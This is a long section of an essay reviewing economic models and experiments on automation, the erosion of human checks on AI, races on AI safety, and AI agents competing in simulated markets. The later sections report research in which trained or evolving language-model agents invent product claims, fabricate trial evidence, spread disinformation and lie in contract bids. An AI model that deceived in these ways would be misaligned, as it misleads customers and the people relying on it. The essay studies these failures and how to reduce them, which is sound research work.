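| Firms give all their profits to workers | 58% | 35% |
| Retraining or benefits replace 60% of lost wages, not 30% | 66% | 50% |
| Three of the five firms agree to hold back | 49% for those three, 63% for the others | 35% |
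| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to demand whatever a firm does, so it leaves the reward for automating unchanged. A profit tax takes the same share of profits at every automation rate, so it doesn't change which rate is most profitable. Profit sharing helps, because workers spend some of the money on the firms' product. But no firm would do it voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only 10 cents in sales.

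The tax on automated tasks works because it equals the loss a firm imposes on the others, $\ell(1 - 1/N)$. With a $50,000 wage, the tax would be $14,000 per task.

The gap also closes if displaced workers recover their whole wage, or if all the firms sign an enforceable agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat these as special cases that remove the problem's cause, and they doubt that either will occur.

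Firms might oppose the tax even though it corrects a mistake that costs them money. In the example, each would pay 9.8% of its original wage bill in tax, more than the 6.1% it gains from automating at the jointly best rate. The tax would leave firms better off only if the government returned more than 60% of the revenue to them, in payments that didn't depend on how much they automated. That would leave less for retraining the people who lost their jobs. The government would also have to measure automation inside firms, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. A country that imposed the tax alone might drive the work abroad.

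### What the result depends on

The basic version of the model assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' product, which exaggerates the loss. If owners spent half of their profits on it, the five firms would still automate 58% of tasks, down from 63%. Each firm would recover a little more of what it saved, but its rivals would still bear most of the lost sales.

The assumption that firms are identical matters more to anyone interested in market selection. A retailer with 40% of all sales would bear 40% of the lost demand, so it would have more reason for restraint than a small shop. And because no firm in the model is better at using AI than another, none can grow at the others' expense. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let the number of firms adjust to profits, and excessive automation usually persists. But they don't model competition between firms that use AI well and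 firms that use it badly.

Wages may fall as displaced workers look for jobs, which makes automation less attractive. If wages fell by half in the example, firms would automate only 16.5% of tasks, but the best rate for them jointly would be 2.5%. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that flexible wages affect when the problem appears, not whether it exists. In the June version, they conceded that the problem could disappear if wages fell to the cost of AI, but that this would impoverish the workers who kept their jobs.

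They also added a condition to their most quotable result, that firms in very competitive markets automate at twice the jointly best rate. The result holds only if the friction $k$ is larger than the saving $s$. If $k$ fell from 1 to 0.35 in the example, every firm would automate everything, which would also maximise their combined profit. Workers would keep 30% of their original income and owners would do well. The automation tax would then have no excess automation to correct, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would replace it with a basic income funded by taxes on profits.

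This matters for disempowerment arguments because they concern a world where AI does all the work cheaply, and in that world owners have no selfish reason to slow down. The trap also hurts firms only because they still depend on what people spend. If firms could prosper by selling to each other's AI agents, as the detachment claim supposes, lost wages wouldn't reduce their profits. So the model shows one step towards detachment, in which people lose spending power while firms still depend on it.

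The most serious objection is that lower interest rates could restore the lost demand. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it. If rates then fall far enough, other people and firms borrow those savings and spend them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that there would then be no case for their tax on efficiency grounds, but they argue that the loss is real if rates are already close to zero or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The second condition seems more relevant at present, because economists have recently been blaming high interest rates for weak hiring. The model doesn't cover any of this, because it doesn't include saving or borrowing.

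### The missing white-collar jobs

The trap arises only if AI displaces many workers and they recover just part of their wages. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US offers some evidence of displacement. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

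The researchers say firms never hired the missing workers, and they name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The 700,000 is an actual decline, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that an old trend should have continued. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the group has more than $500 million to spend on things like training workers for an economy with more AI, and that its partners include Microsoft and Anthropic.

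In the model, never hiring someone has nearly the same effect as dismissing her. A graduate who works in a café because an insurer stopped recruiting also spends less than she would have. But beginners earn less than experienced staff, so each missing job removes less demand. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be 4.5% of the white-collar jobs expected from the trend, far below the 63% in the example.

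Official data also show that employment in 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*. Customer service lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%. But Yale's Budget Lab has found little sign of disruption from AI across the whole economy so far, according to Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026).

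Semafor's *AI’s impact on the economy* cites a study by Ramp in which companies expanded their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after they adopted AI. This counts against the simplest version of the displacement assumption, in which every automated task eliminates a job at the firm that automates it. It doesn't rule out overall job losses, because those companies may have grown by taking business from others that then cut staff.

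The most important unknown is probably how much of their wages displaced workers recover. Among white-collar workers who changed jobs at the end of 2025, 40% accepted a pay cut of more than 10%, so most kept at least 90% of their pay, according to Revelio Labs figures in Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026). If displaced workers recovered 90% on average, the five firms in the example would automate 69% of tasks, compared with a jointly best rate of 65%, and the trap would hardly matter. The true average is likely to be lower, since the Revelio figures leave out people who are still looking for work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite older research that found large and lasting losses after layoffs.

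Recovery could also take years. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the clearest sign of the trap, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement isn't yet large enough for this to show, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. Axios' *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022, but their output has kept growing.

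## Models of what human checks cost a competing firm

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas left human checks out of their model of automation. Economists who have modelled these checks find that a firm can lose them even without competitive pressure, because it is expensive to keep someone looking for mistakes that AI rarely makes.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

An insurer can see whether an adjuster approved a claim, but not how carefully she read it. It can instead pay her a bonus when her decision turns out to be right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that using such incentives to get consistent oversight becomes more expensive as AI improves, because when AI errors are rare, a careful reviewer spends nearly all her effort on output that was already correct. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the increase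 in pay is sharp.

As a simplified illustration, suppose that checking a claim costs the reviewer 1 in effort and always catches an error. The AI errs with probability $p$, and the firm pays a bonus $b$ only when the final result is right. If she checks, she gets $b - 1$. If she approves the claim unread, she gets $(1-p)b$ on average. Checking is worth her while only if

$$b \ge \frac{1}{p}$$

The firm pays $1/p$ on every claim if it offers this bonus, and loses $pD$ on average if it doesn't, where $D$ is the damage from an error. It therefore pays for the check only if $D$ exceeds $1/p^2$, although the check is worth the effort whenever $D$ exceeds $1/p$.

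| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per claim | Damage at which a check is worth its real cost | Damage at which the firm pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the error rate is 1% and an error does 5,000 in damage, a check that takes effort worth 1 prevents an average loss of 50. But the firm would have to pay 100 for the check, so it skips it. Competition can't be the reason it does so, because this firm has no rivals.

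Knowledge at Wharton lists three rational responses to the paradox. A firm may adopt advanced AI late or only in part, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The third response can be the cheapest. In the example with 5,000 of damage, reliable AI costs the firm 50 per claim without checks and 100 with them. AI that errs ten times as often costs 10 per claim with checks, because a bonus of 10 is enough to keep the reviewer alert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar result by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which organisations may invest less in AI reliability so that people keep gathering information.

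The example probably exaggerates the problem for permanent staff, because it assumes the firm can only offer rewards. If the firm could fine the reviewer 100 for each error she missed, she would check every claim to avoid the fine, and the firm would need to pay her only 1 per claim. Employers can rarely fine people, but they can dismiss them. If one claim in 10,000 contains an error, the threat of dismissal works as long as losing the job would hurt her more than the effort of 10,000 checks. At 100 checks a day, that is 100 days of effort, and losing a good job may well be worse. The threat works only if the firm learns of missed errors and can trace them to her.

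### Planted errors and selective checks

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, sustaining any given level of effort costs at least an amount proportional to $1/p$. For a fixed set of tasks, more elaborate pay rules, including random spot checks, comparisons with other reviewers and bonuses for overall accuracy, also become more expensive without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Under these rules, though, the minimum cost grows much more slowly, in line with $\log(1/p)$ for a risk-neutral reviewer.

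Pooling tasks can still save a lot of money. In the illustration with a 1% error rate, a bonus paid only for a flawless batch of 100 claims would cost about 1.6 per claim instead of 100. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the bonus for the same batch would cost about 100 per claim, and the firm would need batches of thousands of claims to bring the cost down.

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is for the firm to plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of cases where it already knows the right answer, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her expected reward for checking then depends on how often the firm plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. If the firm plants errors in 5% of claims and pays 20 for each one she catches, checking a claim earns her 1 on average, which covers her effort. If each planted error also costs 10 to prepare, the firm spends 1.5 per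 claim in total. At a 1% AI error rate, the firm would then pay for checks once an error did more than 150 of damage, compared with 10,000 under the ordinary bonus.

The planted errors have to look real, or the reviewer will search only for those. They also have to resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes, which a firm may not know until one has cost it money. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data. In the survey, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%, but they assumed that the labellers would respond to incentives as the model predicts.

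Real people may respond less neatly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses meant to reduce excessive reliance on AI improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks, and some relied on the AI less even where it was clearly better.

A firm can also check fewer cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people make less effort when the AI is confident. The best policy it found automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. If a tenth of claims contain 80% of the errors and the firm can tell which tenth, the error rate among those claims is 8% instead of 1%. The necessary bonus then falls from 100 to 12.5, and checks on those claims pay for themselves once an error causes more than about 156 in damage.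 The remaining fifth of the errors go unchecked.

This depends on someone knowing where the AI tends to fail. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls this knowledge a "third skill", separate from reviewing AI output and correcting it. He also recommends making inspection faster, for example with AI tools that help people audit other AI output.

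### Reviewers who stop checking

A firm can lose a check without deciding to drop it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over and check nothing. The value to her of checking with effort $s$ is

$$(1-p_a)\,G\,\phi(s) - C(s)$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the AI is right, $G$ is what she gains by correcting an error, $\phi(s)$ is her chance of finding one, and $C(s)$ is the cost of her effort. If even the first minute of checking costs her more than it gains, she rationally does none. She needn't be lazy or trust the AI too much. Her employer would often want her to continue, because a failure usually costs the employer more than it costs her.

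Workers in this model switch abruptly between doing all their tasks themselves and handing all of them to the AI, because their payoff changes in a straight line with the share they hand over. In an illustration using payoffs from the paper's example, success is worth 8 to a worker and failure is worth −6. She succeeds 75% of the time by herself, with effort that takes 1 off her payoff, and can't spot any of the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the work herself, because that gives her 3.5 on average, compared with 3.1 for handing it over. If the AI improves to 70%, handing the work over gives her 3.8, so she does that, and the improvement in the AI lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%.

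Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The calculation illustrates the method for one person and doesn't test the theory.

They suggest training workers to find AI errors, giving them more of the benefit when the result is right, or paying them for checks that the employer can observe. Paying for observable checks avoids the problem of rare errors, because the worker is paid whether or not she finds one. But if an insurer pays workers for the time a claim file stays open, they may leave files open without reading them.

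*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds a range in which the worker has stopped supplying human effort that the firm still wants. In the paper's model, the worker ignores what the AI costs the firm on each additional project, so she takes on more projects and puts less effort into each than the firm would like.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, explain why a firm might respond by redesigning the job. In their model, a careful worker always produces good output, while a careless one does so with probability $q$. The firm pays a wage only for good output and can't fine her for bad. To make care worthwhile, the wage must be at least

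$$\frac{c_H - c_L}{1-q}$$

where $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of careful and careless work. Bastani and Cachon's paradox arises because better AI shrinks the bottom of a similar fraction. Fahn and colleagues focus on the top. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, so the difference in effort grows.

Both the firm and the worker can lose from this. Suppose good output is worth 100, careful work costs the worker 10, careless work costs her 6 and $q$ is 80%. The firm pays 20 for careful work and keeps 80, and the worker is 10 better off than if she had no job. AI then lowers her two costs to 9 and 2. Careful work now requires a wage of 35, which would leave the firm with 65. The firm does better with careless work, for which it pays 2 on average and keeps 78. The firm has lost 2 and the worker has lost 10, although careful work would have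 created more value than before.

The firm may not escape by banning AI, because workers can adopt it themselves. Fahn and colleagues find that workers may do so even when it leaves both them and the firm worse off. Their model has no rival selling the same product, but the labour market can make things worse. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, which leaves workers with fewer alternatives and makes bad jobs easier to fill.

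### What competition adds

A firm may keep a check that costs more than it saves, out of caution or concern for customers, but competition makes that harder. In the first illustration, with a 1% error rate and 5,000 of damage per error, an insurer that pays the ordinary bonus spends 100 per claim to save 50. If it would earn 80 per claim without the check, it still earns 30 with it. If competition cuts the 80 to 40, keeping the check means losing 10 per claim. A check that pays for itself is more likely to survive competition, because an insurer that drops it will have higher costs than rivals that keep it.

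Thin margins can lead a firm to drop even a check that saves more than it costs, if they leave the firm with little capital. An insurer with reserves of 2,000 can lose only 2,000 of its own money, even if an error does 5,000 of damage. Preventing a 1% chance of that error is worth only 20 to its owners, because policyholders or other creditors bear the other 3,000.

Faster rivals add a cost that better incentives can't remove. With planted errors, a check costs 1.5 per claim and pays for itself if an error would cause more than 150 in damage. But if waiting for the reviewer also loses the firm 20 of business per claim to faster rivals, that threshold rises to 2,150.

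The case for removing checks is strongest when the damage falls on outsiders or on customers who don't notice it. If the insurer bears only a fifth of the damage, the threshold with planted errors rises from 150 to 750, even without delay. If it bears none, making checks cheaper doesn't help, because the insurer has no financial reason to run them. Dropping them also gives it a cost advantage over more careful rivals, who then feel pressure to do the same.

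### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original formal model of a race to the bottom in AI. In it, several teams of developers race to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

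A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e = 1$, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead of the next team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$. It prefers this to losing if $s - \Delta > (1-e)s$, which means $s > \Delta/e$. So the leader can't safely go above

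$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

unless its lead is at least $e$, in which case it can choose full safety. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 20% safety under full enmity and 40% if enmity is 0.5.

The model gives the following averages when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$:

| Case | Winner's average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, known capabilities, $\mu = 1$ | 33% |
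| Five teams instead of two | 17% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 58% |
| No team knows any capability, including its own | 50% |
| $\mu = 4$ instead of 1 | 77% |

More teams increase the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. Enmity between teams increases it because the runner-up will accept more risk to avoid losing. With a larger $\mu$, teams more often win through skill rather than by cutting safety.

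Teams can have more reason to cut safety when they know how their capabilities compare. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from each cut. When two teams know they are almost level, a small cut decides the race, so each has a reason to cut more than the other. This complicates the case for transparency between competitors, although they need information about safety, rather than capabilities, to verify an agreement.

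The model fits AI developers better than insurers, because it assumes that one team wins everything and a disaster hits everyone. Insurers usually share a market and pay for many of their own mistakes. Later models show that bearing the losses from its own mistakes may not be enough to make a company work safely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which two companies choose each round between advancing 1 step safely and 1.5 steps unsafely, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize. Unsafe work increases a company's own risk of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

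*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria of such a race for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. Both companies choose to be unsafe if an unsafe company's chance of losing everything is below about 51.5%, and both choose to be safe if it is above about 92.1%. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A widely believed forecast that rivals will be unsafe could then lead companies to be unsafe themselves.

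The chance of being caught also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team may be caught and lose its earnings for that round. If unsafe work is 50% faster, an unsafe team competing against one safe team gets 60% of a round's earnings instead of half. A chance of being caught above one in six outweighs that gain, leaving aside any prize for winning the whole race.

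*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that restraint can be stable without an enforceable agreement. The leading company pauses once its capabilities are too far above what safety research can handle, and resumes when safety research or its rival catches up. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all make restraint easier to sustain. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development.

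### Oversight rules that compete

Firms in these races calculate their best move, but checks can also spread or disappear because some firms grow faster than others. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats a firm's internal rules as competitors. The fitness of a rule is the performance it brings minus the cost of monitoring, enforcing and updating it:

$$V_j = f_j - c_j$$

Rules with above-average fitness become more common. A costly oversight rule therefore becomes less common unless it improves performance enough to offset its cost, for instance by helping people and AI agents work well together.

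Selection may still be slow. Suppose fitness is a firm's yearly growth rate, and a review rule makes insurers grow 3 percentage points more slowly. The market share of insurers with the rule would take about 73 years to fall from 50% to 10%. With a gap of 30 points, it would take about seven years. Harré doesn't estimate the gap for any real rule. The performance term also leaves out benefits to outsiders, so a rule that protects them but lowers the firm's performance would become less common however valuable it was.

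In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) show how competition between groups could protect ways of working that rely less on AI. In their model, people learn creative skills by copying the best person they can find. Some use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute that produces most of the output. Substitution improves the average result at first, but it also makes results more alike, so fewer people happen to improve on the best example.

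When everyone can learn from everyone else, using AI as a substitute spreads until everyone does it. Yet groups that use AI as a complement do better in the long run. In one simulation, they overtook the others after 18 rounds of learning. If people learn mostly within their own group, a group that uses AI as a complement can keep doing so long enough to benefit, and other groups then copy it. In repeated simulations, this happened only when at least about 90% of learning stayed within the group.

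An insurer whose adjusters decide claims themselves and ask AI for a second opinion resembles a group of complement users. Its habits would survive more easily if insurers developed their own methods and the market later rewarded the best. But consultants and software vendors spread the same practices among insurers, which weakens the boundary between groups. The comparison is loose because Zhong and colleagues model variety in creative work, not error correction. They also acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support.

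Harré reaches a different conclusion from Zhong and colleagues partly because their models count different things. In Harré's model, rules compete on their net return to the firm, so expensive oversight tends to lose. In Zhong and colleagues' model, each person who compares results today sees the more human practice as worse, but its benefit to the group grows over time. A check on AI could fit either model. If its main benefit is preventing one disaster every ten years, an insurer that compares itself with its rivals every quarter will probably see only the cost.

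### When a check survives competition

A rough condition for a check to pay for itself combines the costs and benefits in these models:

$$v + r\,p\,q\,D > m + t$$

On the left, $v$ is what customers will pay extra for a checked decision, $r$ is the share of the damage the firm bears, $q$ is the chance the reviewer catches an error, and $p$ and $D$ are the error rate and the damage, as before. On the right, $m$ is the cost of an attentive check and $t$ is the business lost to delay, both per claim.

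Suppose that 1% of claims contain an error that causes 5,000 in damage, that reviewers catch 80% of these errors, and that the insurer pays for a fifth of the damage. The check then saves the insurer 8 per claim. If an attentive check costs 1.5 and the delay costs 20, the insurer would do better without the check. It could keep the check profitably if customers paid 15 more for a reviewed decision, or if courts made it pay for all the damage, which would raise the saving to 40. It could also avoid the delay by moving the review to the evening, if errors can still be corrected by then.

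Competition affects several of these quantities. Faster rivals increase $t$. Rivals that advertise human review may increase $v$, if customers can tell whether the review is real. As AI improves, $p$ falls, and eventually many checks aren't worth even the reviewer's effort, so firms can drop them without giving up a useful safeguard.

The chance of catching errors, $q$, is easy to overestimate. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. Reviewers may also lose the skill to find errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI to keep their skill.

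Even if a human check is profitable, a firm may drop it unless the manager knows that it is. A long run of claims without errors can make the check look useless, so she needs records from many firms or a test with planted errors. The check also has to matter to an owner or lender who will still have a stake in the firm when an error occurs.

A law can make insurers keep a human check that costs more than it saves, but it doesn't give the reviewer a reason to read the claims. Knowledge at Wharton warns that requiring a "human in the loop" without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. Regulators could address this by planting errors in the claims themselves and publishing how many each insurer's reviewers catch.

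## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

Harré's model predicts which rules will spread, given the benefits and drawbacks of each. In a simulated market, researchers can instead let AI agents compete and see which behaviour spreads. Since 2025, several teams have had agents do arithmetic, make sales pitches, bid for contracts and run vending machines. Their results are only indirect evidence about the oversight claim, because none of these markets includes a firm with human checks.

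### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population of 20 AI agents that solve arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task.

In the two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude did the rewriting, with instructions to vary the prompt but no hint about what would improve it. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and the researchers did ten runs under each of three sets of rules:

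- Accuracy market. A wrong answer cost 500, and long answers cost nothing extra.
- Token market. Every token, a word or fragment of a word that the model writes, cost 1. Wrong answers cost nothing.
- Neutral condition. There was no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents that they also picked at random.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
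|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't scheme or try to adapt. Bankruptcy and copying changed the population instead. In the first round, the average agent lost money in both markets. With 37% accuracy, it lost about 215 per sum in the accuracy market, and in the token market it spent 309 to earn 100. By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the surviving agents descended from the same one of the original 20.

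The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but with only ten runs, it could still be real. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them, in which case some of the rise to 94% may have come from the rewriting and not from the market. The fall to 10% is harder to attribute to rewriting, because it went in the opposite direction.

### Correlated traits

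The token market paid the same for right and wrong answers, but accuracy still collapsed because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning they change together under selection because they share a cause. A model multiplies five-digit numbers more reliably when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The token market bankrupted the agents that wrote a lot, and so removed the ones that could multiply accurately.

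An insurer could make the same mistake when choosing a claims agent. If it keeps whichever agent costs least to run, it may end up with one that rarely asks customers for missing documents, because every question costs money.

Both sides of the argument about competition can use this experiment. In the accuracy market, agents went from getting most sums wrong to getting nearly all of them right when errors were fined, which is how market discipline should work. In the token market, pressure on costs ruined the product, whose quality was not priced, even though no agent was reckless or selfish in the ordinary sense. The agents met Lewontin's conditions in both markets, as Hendrycks expects AI systems to, but opposite behaviour won because the markets priced different things.

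Most real markets reward both low cost and high quality. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per sum than those in the token market and got 84 more sums right in every hundred. If a market charged for both tokens and errors, the accuracy-market agents would have a lower total charge only if the price of an error were more than that of about 337 tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that prices both.

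The token market is also unusual because its customers keep paying for wrong answers, whereas someone buying arithmetic can normally check it and stop buying if it's wrong. The researchers see more danger in fields where people can't or don't bother to check the work. Decisions to refuse insurance claims are probably an example.

### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on competition and honesty is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title refers to Moloch, an ancient god of sacrifice whom the blogger Scott Alexander made a symbol of destructive competition. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience.

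In the sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for the same Amazon product. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with its own life story, explained what they thought of the pitches and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model only on the pitch that most customers preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought. They repeated this with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o then looked for false or harmful content in what the models wrote before and after training.

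El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

These figures make the results sound more dramatic than they are. Nobody bought anything, and "6.3% more sales" means that customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons. The sales and election figures also combine results from differently trained models. The model that gained 6.3% in sales produced only 5.7% more misrepresentation, while the 14.0% increase came from a model that gained 5.9% in sales. The percentages also describe growth from low starting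 points. The table below keeps each model's results together, using text feedback throughout.

| Setting and model | Comparisons won against the original model | False or harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
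| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Most types of harmful content increased, but usually only slightly. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou also tested an audience with demographic profiles instead of life stories. With this audience, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation hardly changed and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

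Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only read the descriptions. One pitch promised a soft silicone watch case, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Nobody received the case, so nobody could return it, leave a bad review or buy from another seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

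*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers trained Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easy to spot. They rewarded a model almost entirely for how far it moved a simulated juror towards a conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

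This is a much larger effect than El and Zou found, and the prosecutor had no competitor. Rewarding a model for persuasion was enough to make it invent evidence. Competition may give a firm a reason to train its agents this way, but a monopolist that wanted more sales could do it too. Wei and colleagues limited the damage most when they combined guidance on acceptable tactics, honest examples and penalties for misconduct. A firm could do the same if its owners accepted somewhat less persuasive agents.

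### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts from a client who sees their promises but not their real abilities. After a session, each agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Among agents with no instruction for or against deception, Qwen3-Max won 8% of contracts before this revision and 44% after, while GPT-5 rose from 6% to 48%.

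All six models that Ying and colleagues tested lied in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Lying became only slightly more common while the win rate rose several times over, so much of the improvement may have come from better-written bids. The researchers' conclusion that deception wins contracts is better supported by a test of Qwen, whose strategy won every contract in nine new scenarios when they had steered its reflection towards deception, and 67% when they had steered it towards honesty.

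The simulated client could never check a promise, and the researchers acknowledge that their market leaves out long-term reputation. Outside the simulation, a builder who wins a contract by promising a house in three months still has to build it.

### Markets where lying has a cost

Other experiments do let buyers punish a dishonest seller. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write their own product listings. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure invented features at rates of 63% to 80%. The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when buyers complained, which reduced its sales. Merchants lied much less under this system, but only when reminded after each drop in their rating to reconsider what might have caused it. Merchants that could lie without losing their rating kept lying.

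*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI sellers exploited a market that relied on ratings alone. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could collect by proving the claim false. The deposit works like BCG's proposed guarantor.

AI buyers can also protect themselves to some extent. In the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), buyers could see ratings from earlier customers. When three of the 12 sellers were deceptive, they took less than 5% of revenue. When nine were deceptive, they took 10% to 17%, still far below their share of the sellers. These results are encouraging for the view that customers can discipline firms, but they may not extend to products like insurance, where buyers can take years to learn whether a policy is any good. Car buyers find out soon after the purchase.

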